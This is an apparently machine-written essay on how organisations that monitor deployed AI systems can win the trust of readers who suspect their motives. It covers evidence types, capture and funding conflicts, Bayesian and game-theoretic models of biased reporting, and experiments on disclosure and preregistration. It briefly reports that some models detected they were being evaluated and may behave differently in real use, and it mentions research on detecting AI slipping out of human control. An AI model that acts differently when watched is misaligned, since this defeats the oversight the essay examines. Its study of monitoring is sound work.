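# How bodies that monitor AI in real-world use can earn the trust of people who suspect self-interest

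## What AI monitoring bodies do and why their motives are doubted

Deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about how people use released AI systems, how those systems behave, and what effects they have. A monitoring body is any organisation, public or private, that does this work and publishes its findings. Developers, the companies that build and run the systems, do much of the work. Government agencies, non-profit groups and the maintainers of public incident databases do most of the rest.

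Developers now commonly test a system before release, but in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why such tests cannot replace observation after release. The same system can respond differently to the same request on two occasions. Users bring situations that no tester thought of. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that performance may change once a system has access to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can foresee every consequence of two AI systems interacting. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise keeps tracking the effects of medicines across the population after they reach the market.

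### Three kinds of evidence

Most accounts of the field follow a scheme from *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024). The scheme sorts evidence by where in the supply chain it arises, which also shows who can see it.

Integration and usage data show which firms, sectors and regions have adopted which models. The companies that host the models hold the best records but rarely share them, partly because the figures would help competitors, so outsiders rely on surveys. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates from the 22 October 2026 release that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI, averaged over six surveys, compared with 23.3% of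 firms with one to four.

Application data cover the requests people make while using the product, the tools the system calls, and the points at which it fails. Whoever runs the application keeps these data in its logs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that breaks down the use of Claude by US state and across hundreds of occupations, and separates people who work with the system from those who delegate tasks to it. The conversations behind the figures are private, so readers have to trust that the company has classified them correctly.

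Incident and impact data cover failures, near misses and wider changes in society. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, had reached entry number 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners, so an "incident" in the database need not involve a malfunction. To measure effects on jobs, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their total employment over six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

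Even simple quantities depend heavily on the question asked. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. Measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18%. A few months later, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported 69%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The samples and the wording differ, which must account for some of the gap. The two surveys roughly agree on employment. Nine in ten of the executives also reported no effect at their own firm, in their case over three years.

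### Who does the monitoring

Laws and technical standards usually give the main responsibility to the organisations that develop, supply or deploy AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Some of these companies now publish a good deal about their own customers and staff. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) worked six hours for every hour worked by employees.

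Developers also report their own failures. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began rolling out a new process for reporting such issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The two counts probably differ largely because they use different definitions of an incident.

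Public monitoring bodies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Security Institute. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor meant to give policymakers evidence. METR, the non-profit most often mentioned in the current debate, evaluates the most advanced models. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer and can see its non-public systems and records are called embedded assessors. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

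### How unsettled the methods are

The fullest survey of the field's weaknesses is by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They divided the monitoring of a deployed system into six categories: whether it still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

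Problems turned up in every category. Practitioners said that they had no trusted standards for methods or tools, and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also lacked agreed baselines, so they had no shared threshold for when a deviation should trigger a review. Sets of correct answers for checking a system in live use were often missing. Each incident database applies its own criteria, and participants complained that incident counts depend on news coverage. A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never appear in an incident report. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. The study collects what practitioners and papers reported, so it cannot show how common each problem is, but the complaints from the workshops and the literature largely match.

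Deployment monitoring lacks settled methods, so a monitor that wants a particular answer may only have to pick one defensible definition of "use" or "incident" over another. In a field with settled methods, it would have to break a rule, and a critic could point to the breach. Readers who cannot judge the method have to decide whether to trust the people who chose it.

### Five suspicions

Critics of monitoring bodies accuse them of at least five different things, and evidence for one charge often has no bearing on the next.

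Scholars of corporate power suspect that developers shape the findings. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms by which companies distort the rules, research and public debate that ought to constrain them. They then coded 100 news articles on AI regulation and counted 249 instances of these mechanisms. Several could affect a monitoring body: paying for research, relying on studies that lack rigour, and playing down risks. The paper also cites earlier work on how AI companies skew research by publishing internal results selectively and choosing whom to collaborate with. The count is weaker evidence, partly because a quarter of the articles came from a collection the team had assembled for its coverage of capture. The two coders of each article, working separately, also chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none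 in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture there is.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in many early AI audits described as external, the developer had picked the assessor, paid for the work and defined its scope, and might have been able to veto publication of a bad result.

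A related worry is that monitors soften their own findings to keep their access or contracts. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too closely tied to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take back. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are conflicts of interest, meaning financial, career or personal stakes that could sway a monitor's judgement, whether or not they do. Anthropic accepts part of the argument, writing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*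 that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. These arrangements give monitors a reason to soften findings, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether METR or anyone else has done so, because they cannot see what was cut from a draft.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group on the American right that campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, makes nearly the opposite charge, that monitors exaggerate because alarm brings them grants and authority. The Foundation's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which AI companies order evaluations, safety groups generate alarming incidents and explain what they mean, philanthropists help pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear feeds calls to give evaluators and regulators more power. The Foundation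 sees this as a repeat of the fight over disinformation on social media, and points to people who have moved from that field into AI. One is a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund. The Foundation says the Fund's Hamilton 68 dashboard falsely labelled American users as Russian bots. These careers and grants show who would gain from alarm, but to show exaggeration, a critic would have to demonstrate that a monitor had reported a particular incident as worse than it was. A critic could start with a headline count of tens of thousands of incidents, most without known harm.

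The Foundation objects that investors in AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess them. Bak-Coleman (2026), writing from a quite different position, complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own independence standard lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. People who want AI development stopped have begun to make a similar complaint about the safety movement. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work, has grown too close to the companies and that others should take the lead. However, a donor's stake doesn't settle which way the findings would lean, since someone with shares in a developer might want mild findings that protect the share price, or frightening ones that lead to rules only large companies can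 afford to follow.

The last suspicion is that governments steer the results. The Foundation notes that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US federal government. Birhane and colleagues, who share little else with the Foundation, describe governments and large AI companies as merging, and count governments' adoption of industry talking points as a form of capture. In the most concrete case, a small one, Executive Order 14434 required the Census Bureau to reword its business survey from 19 October 2026. Firms now answer whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the earlier name was artificial intelligence. Willison left open whether this would change the answers, and the note may well prevent confusion. Nobody appears to have wanted a particular number. But the previous wording change nearly doubled measured adoption,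 and this one was imposed on an official survey by executive order in the middle of a series.

These suspicions conflict. Gyges thinks METR is too friendly with Anthropic to restrain it, while the Foundation counts METR, as Anthropic's favoured evaluator, among the people who profit from fear. OpenAI's six disclosed incidents can look like the only ones the company was willing to admit, or like an advertisement for a powerful product. A remedy for one suspicion can also create another problem. Government money would free a monitor from the companies but expose it to the charge of political steering, and a monitor that cuts its ties with developers may lose access to application data that only they hold. Much of the audience consists of factions, groups with a settled position on AI policy that expect their opponents to distort evidence. Each faction tends to hold one or two of these suspicions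 firmly and ignore the others.

### Two replies, and what they leave standing

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the theory that AI companies warn of catastrophe in order to raise their share prices, distract from nearer harms or win rules that shut out competitors. He thinks such a plot would be a stupid business strategy, but his main argument is that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Others were willing to lose money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which could have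 cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views early. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

This evidence answers much of the charge that companies exaggerate AI risk, but much less of the same charge against monitors. An academic with no shares in a developer may still run an institute that depends on grants for studying AI risk. Sincere people can also be wrong, and someone who has believed since 2013 that AI may be catastrophic could be more inclined than others to read an ambiguous incident as a warning. The survey also covers what researchers expect of future systems, whereas a monitoring body reports on systems already in use.

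The other reply is to accuse the critics of self-interest. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, including criticism of METR. All nine spiked after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public warning. Johnston traced much of the traffic to an overlapping network of accounts tied to the AI industry, to political groups working on its behalf and to the White House. He also found critics without known industry ties, including a few on the left. Because he searched by keyword for accounts that were pushing the story, his figures describe the most vocal critics and cannot show how many ordinary readers share the doubt.

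Johnston grants that well-funded groups are trying hard to spread their message about AI risk, that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, and that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Tracing the backlash to the industry does not clear the monitors of self-interest, because an interested party can still make a true accusation.

Neither writer addresses the suspicions that developers choose what a monitor sees, that a monitor goes easy on a company to keep its access, or that a monitor's donors own part of what it assesses. If anything, Johnston's evidence adds to the worry about government steering, since it shows a White House taking sides in the argument over who should monitor AI companies.

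### Why a call for more monitoring draws more doubt than a number

Monitoring bodies publish measurements, and many also publish recommendations, which often include more monitoring. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems slipping out of human control, urges policymakers to fund independent monitoring with ring-fenced, multi-year money from outside the industry. Stein and colleagues ask governments to pay for third-party research and build their own capacity. NIST's survey highlights practitioners' repeated calls for more guidance on methods, and NIST produces such guidance.

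A recommendation to fund monitors would, if followed, bring money or authority to the kind of organisation that made it, while the Census Bureau's 95.7% figure increases nobody's budget. The recommendation is also harder to check. Other researchers can repeat a survey, and Yotzov and colleagues in effect repeated the question about jobs and got a similar answer. Whether society should pay for more monitoring depends on how a person weighs safety against cost and privacy. Stein and Dunlop, who favour monitoring, warn that governments scanning people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. A monitor can also recommend more monitoring whatever it finds, either to contain harm or to make sure there is none, so a sceptical reader learns very little from the request about what the monitor saw.

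The request may still be justified. *Signals in the Noise* describes the organisations best placed to detect such problems as dependent on short-term grants and on the companies they monitor, which is what critics such as Gyges object to. Long-term money from outside the industry would weaken that objection, but it would also give the Foundation for Freedom Online another example of safety experts asking for funds.

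## When a suspicious reader has reason to believe a report

A monitor's findings raise the same problem as its requests for funds, in a milder form. A reader who suspects self-interest has to estimate how likely the monitor was to publish a result even if it were false. The more likely that seems, the less the report should change the reader's mind.

### One report, four readers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, expresses that estimate in numbers. It multiplies the odds a reader gave to a harm before the report by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the harm is real than if it is not.

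Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that an AI system is causing a particular harm, or odds of 3 to 7. An honest monitor with imperfect methods raises an alarm in 90% of cases where the harm exists and in 10% of cases where it does not. An alarm is therefore nine times as likely if the harm exists, so it raises the odds to 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%. An all-clear is nine times as likely if the harm does not exist, so it lowers the probability to about 4.5%.

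Another reader thinks the monitor is equally likely to be honest or to raise an alarm every time, perhaps because alarms attract grants. This reader expects an alarm in 95% of cases with harm (midway between 90% and 100%) and in 55% of cases without it (midway between 10% and 100%). The likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, so an alarm raises the reader's belief in harm from 30% to about 43%. An all-clear still lowers it to about 4.5%, as it did for the trusting reader, because only an honest monitor would issue one.

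The results are reversed for a reader who suspects a whitewash. If the monitor may be one that always gives the all-clear, an alarm is as strong evidence as it would be from a trusted monitor, but an all-clear still leaves a 20% chance of harm. The table adds a fourth reader, who doubts the monitor's competence and thinks there is a 50% chance that it reports at random.

| Reader's view of the monitor | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm after an all-clear |
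|---|---|---|
| Honest | 79% | 4.5% |
| Even odds that it always raises an alarm | 43% | 4.5% |
| Even odds that it always gives the all-clear | 79% | 20% |
| Even odds that it reports at random | 50% | 16% |

Doubts about a monitor's competence weaken both its warnings and its reassurances, but suspicion of a motive weakens only the findings that the motive would produce. Readers with opposite suspicions should therefore doubt different findings from the same monitor. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which thinks that monitors profit from fear, has reason to doubt METR's warnings but not its reassurances. Gyges, who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, has reason to doubt its reassurances but not its warnings.

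Even slight suspicion makes an alarm less convincing. A reader who sees only a 10% chance that the monitor always raises alarms will believe an alarm with 67% confidence, twelve points less than the trusting reader. An alarm also increases suspicion of the monitor. The reader who began with even odds of a rigged monitor puts the chance at about 75% after one alarm, because an honest monitor would have raised an alarm only about a third of the time. A monitor that keeps finding real harms can therefore lose this reader's trust by reporting accurately, though a single all-clear would restore it.

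Real suspicions are often more complicated than those in the table. A monitor that wanted to look balanced could issue all-clears on questions nobody cares about, and those would be weak evidence of its honesty. Some readers also suspect bias without knowing its direction, for example when a monitor's donor owns shares in a developer. If such a reader sees a 25% chance of bias in each direction, the result is the same as in the last row of the table, and both the monitor's warnings and its all-clears become less convincing.

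### What a distrusted speaker can still convey

The readers in the table are guessing whether the monitor is honest. Economists have also studied the case where everybody knows that the speaker has an interest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what listeners can learn from "cheap talk", statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. In the model, the speaker in effect reports only a broad category that contains the truth.

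Suppose the severity of a harm is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, readers match their response to the severity they expect, and the monitor always wants a response 0.1 above the true severity. If readers took exact figures at face value, the monitor would add 0.1 to each. Readers would learn to subtract it, and the monitor would add more, until readers could no longer learn the severity from the figures.

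Two words can remain credible, "mild" for a severity below 0.3 and "severe" for anything above. Readers respond to each word at the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A monitor that sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. As the monitor's bias grows, "mild" covers a smaller range, and at a bias of 0.25 even these two words stop being informative. At the extremes, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing, and messages are worthless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

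Readers have more reason to believe a report when they can check its evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose four developers have systems that fail 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of the time, and each holds records that an outsider could verify. If all stay silent, readers assume the average, 2.5%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. Readers then assume 3.5% for the remaining two, so the developer at 3% publishes too, and readers can infer that the one still silent has the highest failure rate.

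This works only if readers know that the company has the figure and somebody can verify it. Neither condition reliably holds in AI monitoring, because application logs are private and outsiders often do not know what a developer has measured. When a company may not have measured something, its silence about it is much weaker evidence.

A speaker can also commit to a test before knowing the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a suspect and must report whatever the investigation finds. The suspect has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. To win the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty suspect and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows this, so an incriminating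 result raises the judge's estimate of guilt to exactly 50%, which is enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, although only 30% of suspects are guilty.

The judge in this example reasons correctly and the prosecutor conceals nothing, yet the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty suspects. If a monitor commits to a published design, a sceptic can use that design to work out how much evidence an alarm provides. Commitment does not make the design neutral, because the monitor could choose an alarm threshold that it expected to be crossed.

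*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, examines when people who know little about a subject can learn from someone who knows more. The listener has to believe that the speaker is knowledgeable and has a reason to be truthful. That reason can come from shared interests or from circumstances outside the speaker's control, such as a real chance that somebody will check the claim, a penalty for lying, or a visible sacrifice required to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo made that kind of sacrifice when he put his equity at risk on leaving OpenAI.

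In this account, whether a report is believed depends on what the reader perceives. A safeguard may improve a monitor's findings without persuading anyone if nobody has heard of it. One that is announced but not followed may persuade people until someone checks. In terms of Bayes' rule, a safeguard makes findings more accurate if it raises the true likelihood ratio of an alarm, and more believable if it raises readers' estimate of that ratio.

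### How readers respond to funding

Experiments on readers come mostly from medicine, health policy and psychology, where loyalties may be weaker than among factions in AI policy. Kesselheim and colleagues published the best-known experiment on funding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, they approached 503 board-certified internists and recruited 269. Each read three summaries of invented drug trials, which varied in the quality of their methods and in their funding statement. The statement either named no funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

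The doctors distinguished well between strong and weak methods, but they also marked down the company's trials at every level of quality. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the doctors were 32% less willing to prescribe a drug after an industry trial than after one with no stated funder, and half as willing as after an NIH trial. Both figures compare odds, so the differences in the share of doctors willing to prescribe were smaller.

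An editorial in the same issue objected that doctors should judge the data. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* replies that the discount could be rational, because a reader cannot see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting, and a summary can describe good methods even when these faults are present. But it warns that a list of scandals in industry research does not show how much more common these faults are in that research than in other research. A rational reader would need that figure to know how large the discount should be.

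Later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Compared with no disclosure, the doctors' confidence was 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the summary named the company, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the researchers' financial ties. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The team designed the experiment to detect only large effects, and a fall of about one point remains possible.

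Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a description of an invented antipsychotic trial. They rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when company funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not. When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence study results, the same psychiatrists agreed, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10. They did not apply this general belief to the trial they had just rated.

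The psychiatrists did react to the result, rating the version in which the new drug failed to beat the existing one 0.81 points more credible than the version in which it succeeded. This looks like the discount in the table, with readers doubting the finding that somebody would have liked to publish. But Bayes' rule also predicts a larger gap when a company paid, and the gap was about the same either way. Perhaps the psychiatrists assumed that a company was involved with any new antipsychotic, whether or not the summary mentioned one.

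Much of the disagreement between the experiments may come from what participants knew about them. Kesselheim's participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary that takes their side. The French and Dutch doctors did not know what the researchers were testing. People seem to discount research for its interested funding only when something draws their attention to the funding. A monitoring body in a political fight should expect readers to notice who funds it, because its opponents will point it out.

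A February 2023 survey of 1,638 US adults, analysed in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024), shows the same gap between principle and practice. In the survey, 84% called it somewhat or very important that scientists disclose their funders. But when asked what is more likely if a study goes against the interests of the organisation running it, 70% said the scientists would not publish the finding.

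That answer amounts to suspecting a whitewash. People who suspect one should give little weight to a developer's report that it found nothing wrong with its own system, but considerable weight to its admissions of problems. Yet 84% of the same respondents were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information. Many apparently trust scientists themselves but expect their employers to bury bad news.

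### When the speaker has something to lose

If readers discount what a speaker would have said anyway, a statement against the speaker's own side should persuade them more. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) takes this idea from Calvert's formal model, in which a biased adviser is especially informative when he rejects a policy that everyone expected him to support. Such advice can be "enough to reverse prior preferences".

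In May 2010, Berinsky tested corrections of the false rumour that President Obama's health law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. His online experiment had 1,701 respondents, according to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a summary of the research. Some read only the rumour. Others also read a correction citing the American Medical Association and a large association for retired people. Two other groups read that correction with an added quotation from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. A control group read nothing.

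Of the people who read nothing, 50% rejected the rumour, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's quotation. Rejection was about ten points higher with any of the three corrections than with the rumour alone, and the differences among the corrections could be due to chance. Among the 55% of respondents who passed two attention checks, the Republican's correction did best, but its lead over the non-partisan correction was only marginally significant, and its lead over the Democrat's was not significant.

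In that attentive group, the Republican was the most effective speaker for both Democrats and Republicans, although the groups were too small for firm conclusions. If people simply followed their own party's politicians, the Democrat should have been most effective with Democrats. However, the Republican, Senator John Isakson, had helped draft the provisions behind the rumour, so he was defending his own work as well as contradicting his party.

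The benefit had faded a week later. Rejection of the rumour had dropped by about ten points among those who had read the Republican's correction, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. In a second experiment that autumn, with 1,000 people, the corrections' advantage had also shrunk after a month. Asking people who had read only the rumour to recall who had spoken its most alarming lines also seemed to make them less likely to reject it. A monitor that repeats an accusation at length when answering it may likewise make people less likely to reject the accusation.

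A source can also lose credibility by taking sides. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the experiment reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement lost trust in the journal. They also rated US scientists in general as less informed and less impartial, though that effect was much smaller. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not detectably rise. A monitor that takes sides in a policy dispute may therefore lose its opponents' trust without gaining much from its allies, and may also somewhat reduce trust in other monitors.

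### Whether openness and preregistration persuade

People say that openness matters when they decide whether to believe a scientific finding. In a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 US adults, reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said it matters that scientists share their data and methods and are completely transparent about the methods. Disclosure of funders mattered to 63% and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%.

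Experiments give weaker and less consistent evidence. In *Open Science and public trust in science*, Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 Germans and ran an experiment with 588 more. Open materials, data and code raised trust in both studies, though less consistently in the experiment. The team had also hoped that openness would offset people's distrust of privately funded research, but found no evidence that it did. For a monitor that takes developers' money, this second result matters more.

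Perhaps readers do not know what openness is for. ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, an account of the German work, concludes that openness can raise trust if someone explains it well. At SIPS (2025), a psychology conference in Budapest, researchers described a test of this idea. In a representative Austrian survey of 276 people, they gave some participants a short introduction to open science before showing them research summaries. The introduction did not produce the gain in trust they had expected.

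A visible label works better on insiders than on the public. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* tested the small badges that some journals print on papers to mark open data, open materials or preregistration. Awarded badges raised students' and scientists' trust, but among 257 members of the public they brought no clear gain over showing no badges.

Announcing reforms can even reduce trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted psychology less after learning about its proposed reforms. The researchers who ran that experiment thought participants might have been unpleasantly surprised that these safeguards were not already normal practice. But the text about reforms also began by describing failed replications, which may have caused the drop in trust. A monitoring body that announces a new conflict-of-interest rule could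 provoke the same surprise.

Preregistration means publishing the question, measures, analysis and, for a monitor, the alarm threshold before seeing the data. There is a strong case for it as a check on selective analysis, but the evidence that it persuades readers is poor. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) asked active researchers in psychology how much they trusted an invented caffeine study, which was described as either preregistered or not. A pilot had strongly suggested that preregistration increases trust. In the full study, the team excluded 68% of the completed responses because the participants failed questions about the details that distinguished the versions. The results from the remaining 209 participants were ambiguous.

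*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of that difficulty. Participants first had to answer questions correctly about a glossary of research terms. They then acted as jurors in invented criminal cases in which research on false memories cast doubt on a witness. There were four groups of about 90 people, two of people with doctorates and two of laypeople. Participants rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales.

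Laypeople were about equally confident in preregistered studies (60.45) and studies that weren't preregistered (60.44). The data were about twelve times more probable if preregistration made no difference to their confidence than if it did. People with doctorates rated preregistered studies about three points higher, but the evidence for an effect was inconclusive. Sample size had a far larger effect. Increasing it from about 10 to about 1,000 participants raised confidence from 43 to 70 among people with doctorates and from 53 to 68 among laypeople. A realistic difference in sample size would probably matter less than this extreme contrast.

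Wiechert and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Song and others, in which both academics and the general public rated researchers who followed open-science practices, and their studies, as more reliable. Results may differ partly because of how prominently a study presents the practice and whether it appears beside a more familiar cue such as sample size. On balance, openness sometimes helps a little with the public, but preregistration by itself hardly helps.

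### Accurate findings and believed findings

Choosing methods for how well they persuade readers is risky, as sample size shows. Laypeople understand sample size and respond to it strongly, but a large sample reduces only random error. A developer could analyse ten million conversations and still mislead readers if it left out the customers whose use was most worrying. Readers who took the ten million as a mark of quality would greatly overestimate the report's likelihood ratio. Preregistration, by contrast, restricts what a monitor can do with its data, but laypeople in the juror experiment gave it no credit.

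Who presents a claim can affect whether people believe it without affecting its accuracy. The rumour Berinsky studied was false no matter who denied it. A monitor could exploit this by recruiting a well-known sceptic to present findings the sceptic had never examined. If the sceptic had checked the data and been free to publish a dissent, the endorsement would also be evidence that the analysis was sound, because a bad analysis would have been less likely to receive it.

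Monitors may also reach suspicious readers through experts. In Wiechert's experiment, people with doctorates were about 5 points more confident in replications than in single studies, and about 7 points more confident in analyses combining many studies than in single ones. Laypeople made no such distinction. Letting outsiders repeat its work may therefore do little to increase the public's trust in a monitor directly, but it can convince specialists whom different factions already trust. Lupia and McCubbins's conditions suggest that these specialists could then persuade the factions that trust them.

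Even readers who believe the evidence may not act on it. Wiechert and colleagues varied several features, including sample size, but none changed the participants' judgements of guilt. Participants who found the research more reliable were no more inclined to acquit. The cases were fictional and the verdicts had no consequences. Still, someone deciding whether to support a rule on AI also weighs costs, values and loyalties, and may accept all of a monitor's figures without changing position.

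## Who pays for the monitoring

Readers sometimes trust a finding less because of who paid for it. Evidence from pollution audits, drug trials and credit ratings suggests that they are often right to do so, although the distortion varies greatly with how the payment works.

### Four ways money can change a finding

Whoever pays for the monitoring may also choose the monitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

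A developer that hires several monitors and chooses which report to publish can mislead readers even if every monitor is honest. Suppose it privately hires three monitors like the honest one in the earlier example, each wrong 10% of the time and with unrelated errors, and publishes only the report it likes best. If the harm exists, the developer will have an all-clear to publish 27% of the time, compared with 10% if it had hired one monitor. A reader who began with a 30% estimate of harm should lower it to about 10% on seeing that all-clear, not to the 4.5% that a report from a single honest monitor would justify.

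A payer may also decide whether to renew the monitor's contract. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it feared upsetting a valuable client.

A payer's influence over the questions is harder to notice. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design AI audits, describes a "cooperative audit" of the hiring-software company Pymetrics, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. Every answer in such an audit can be accurate even if nobody examines the worst problem. The payer may also influence how the conclusions are worded. A monitor can describe a 3% failure rate as "rare" or as "one failure in every 33 uses", and only readers who look up the figure will know that both phrases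 describe the same rate.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay monitors comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. A 1996 court order required certain plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

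*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the scheme had on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

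Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
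- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old arrangement, without warning their auditors.

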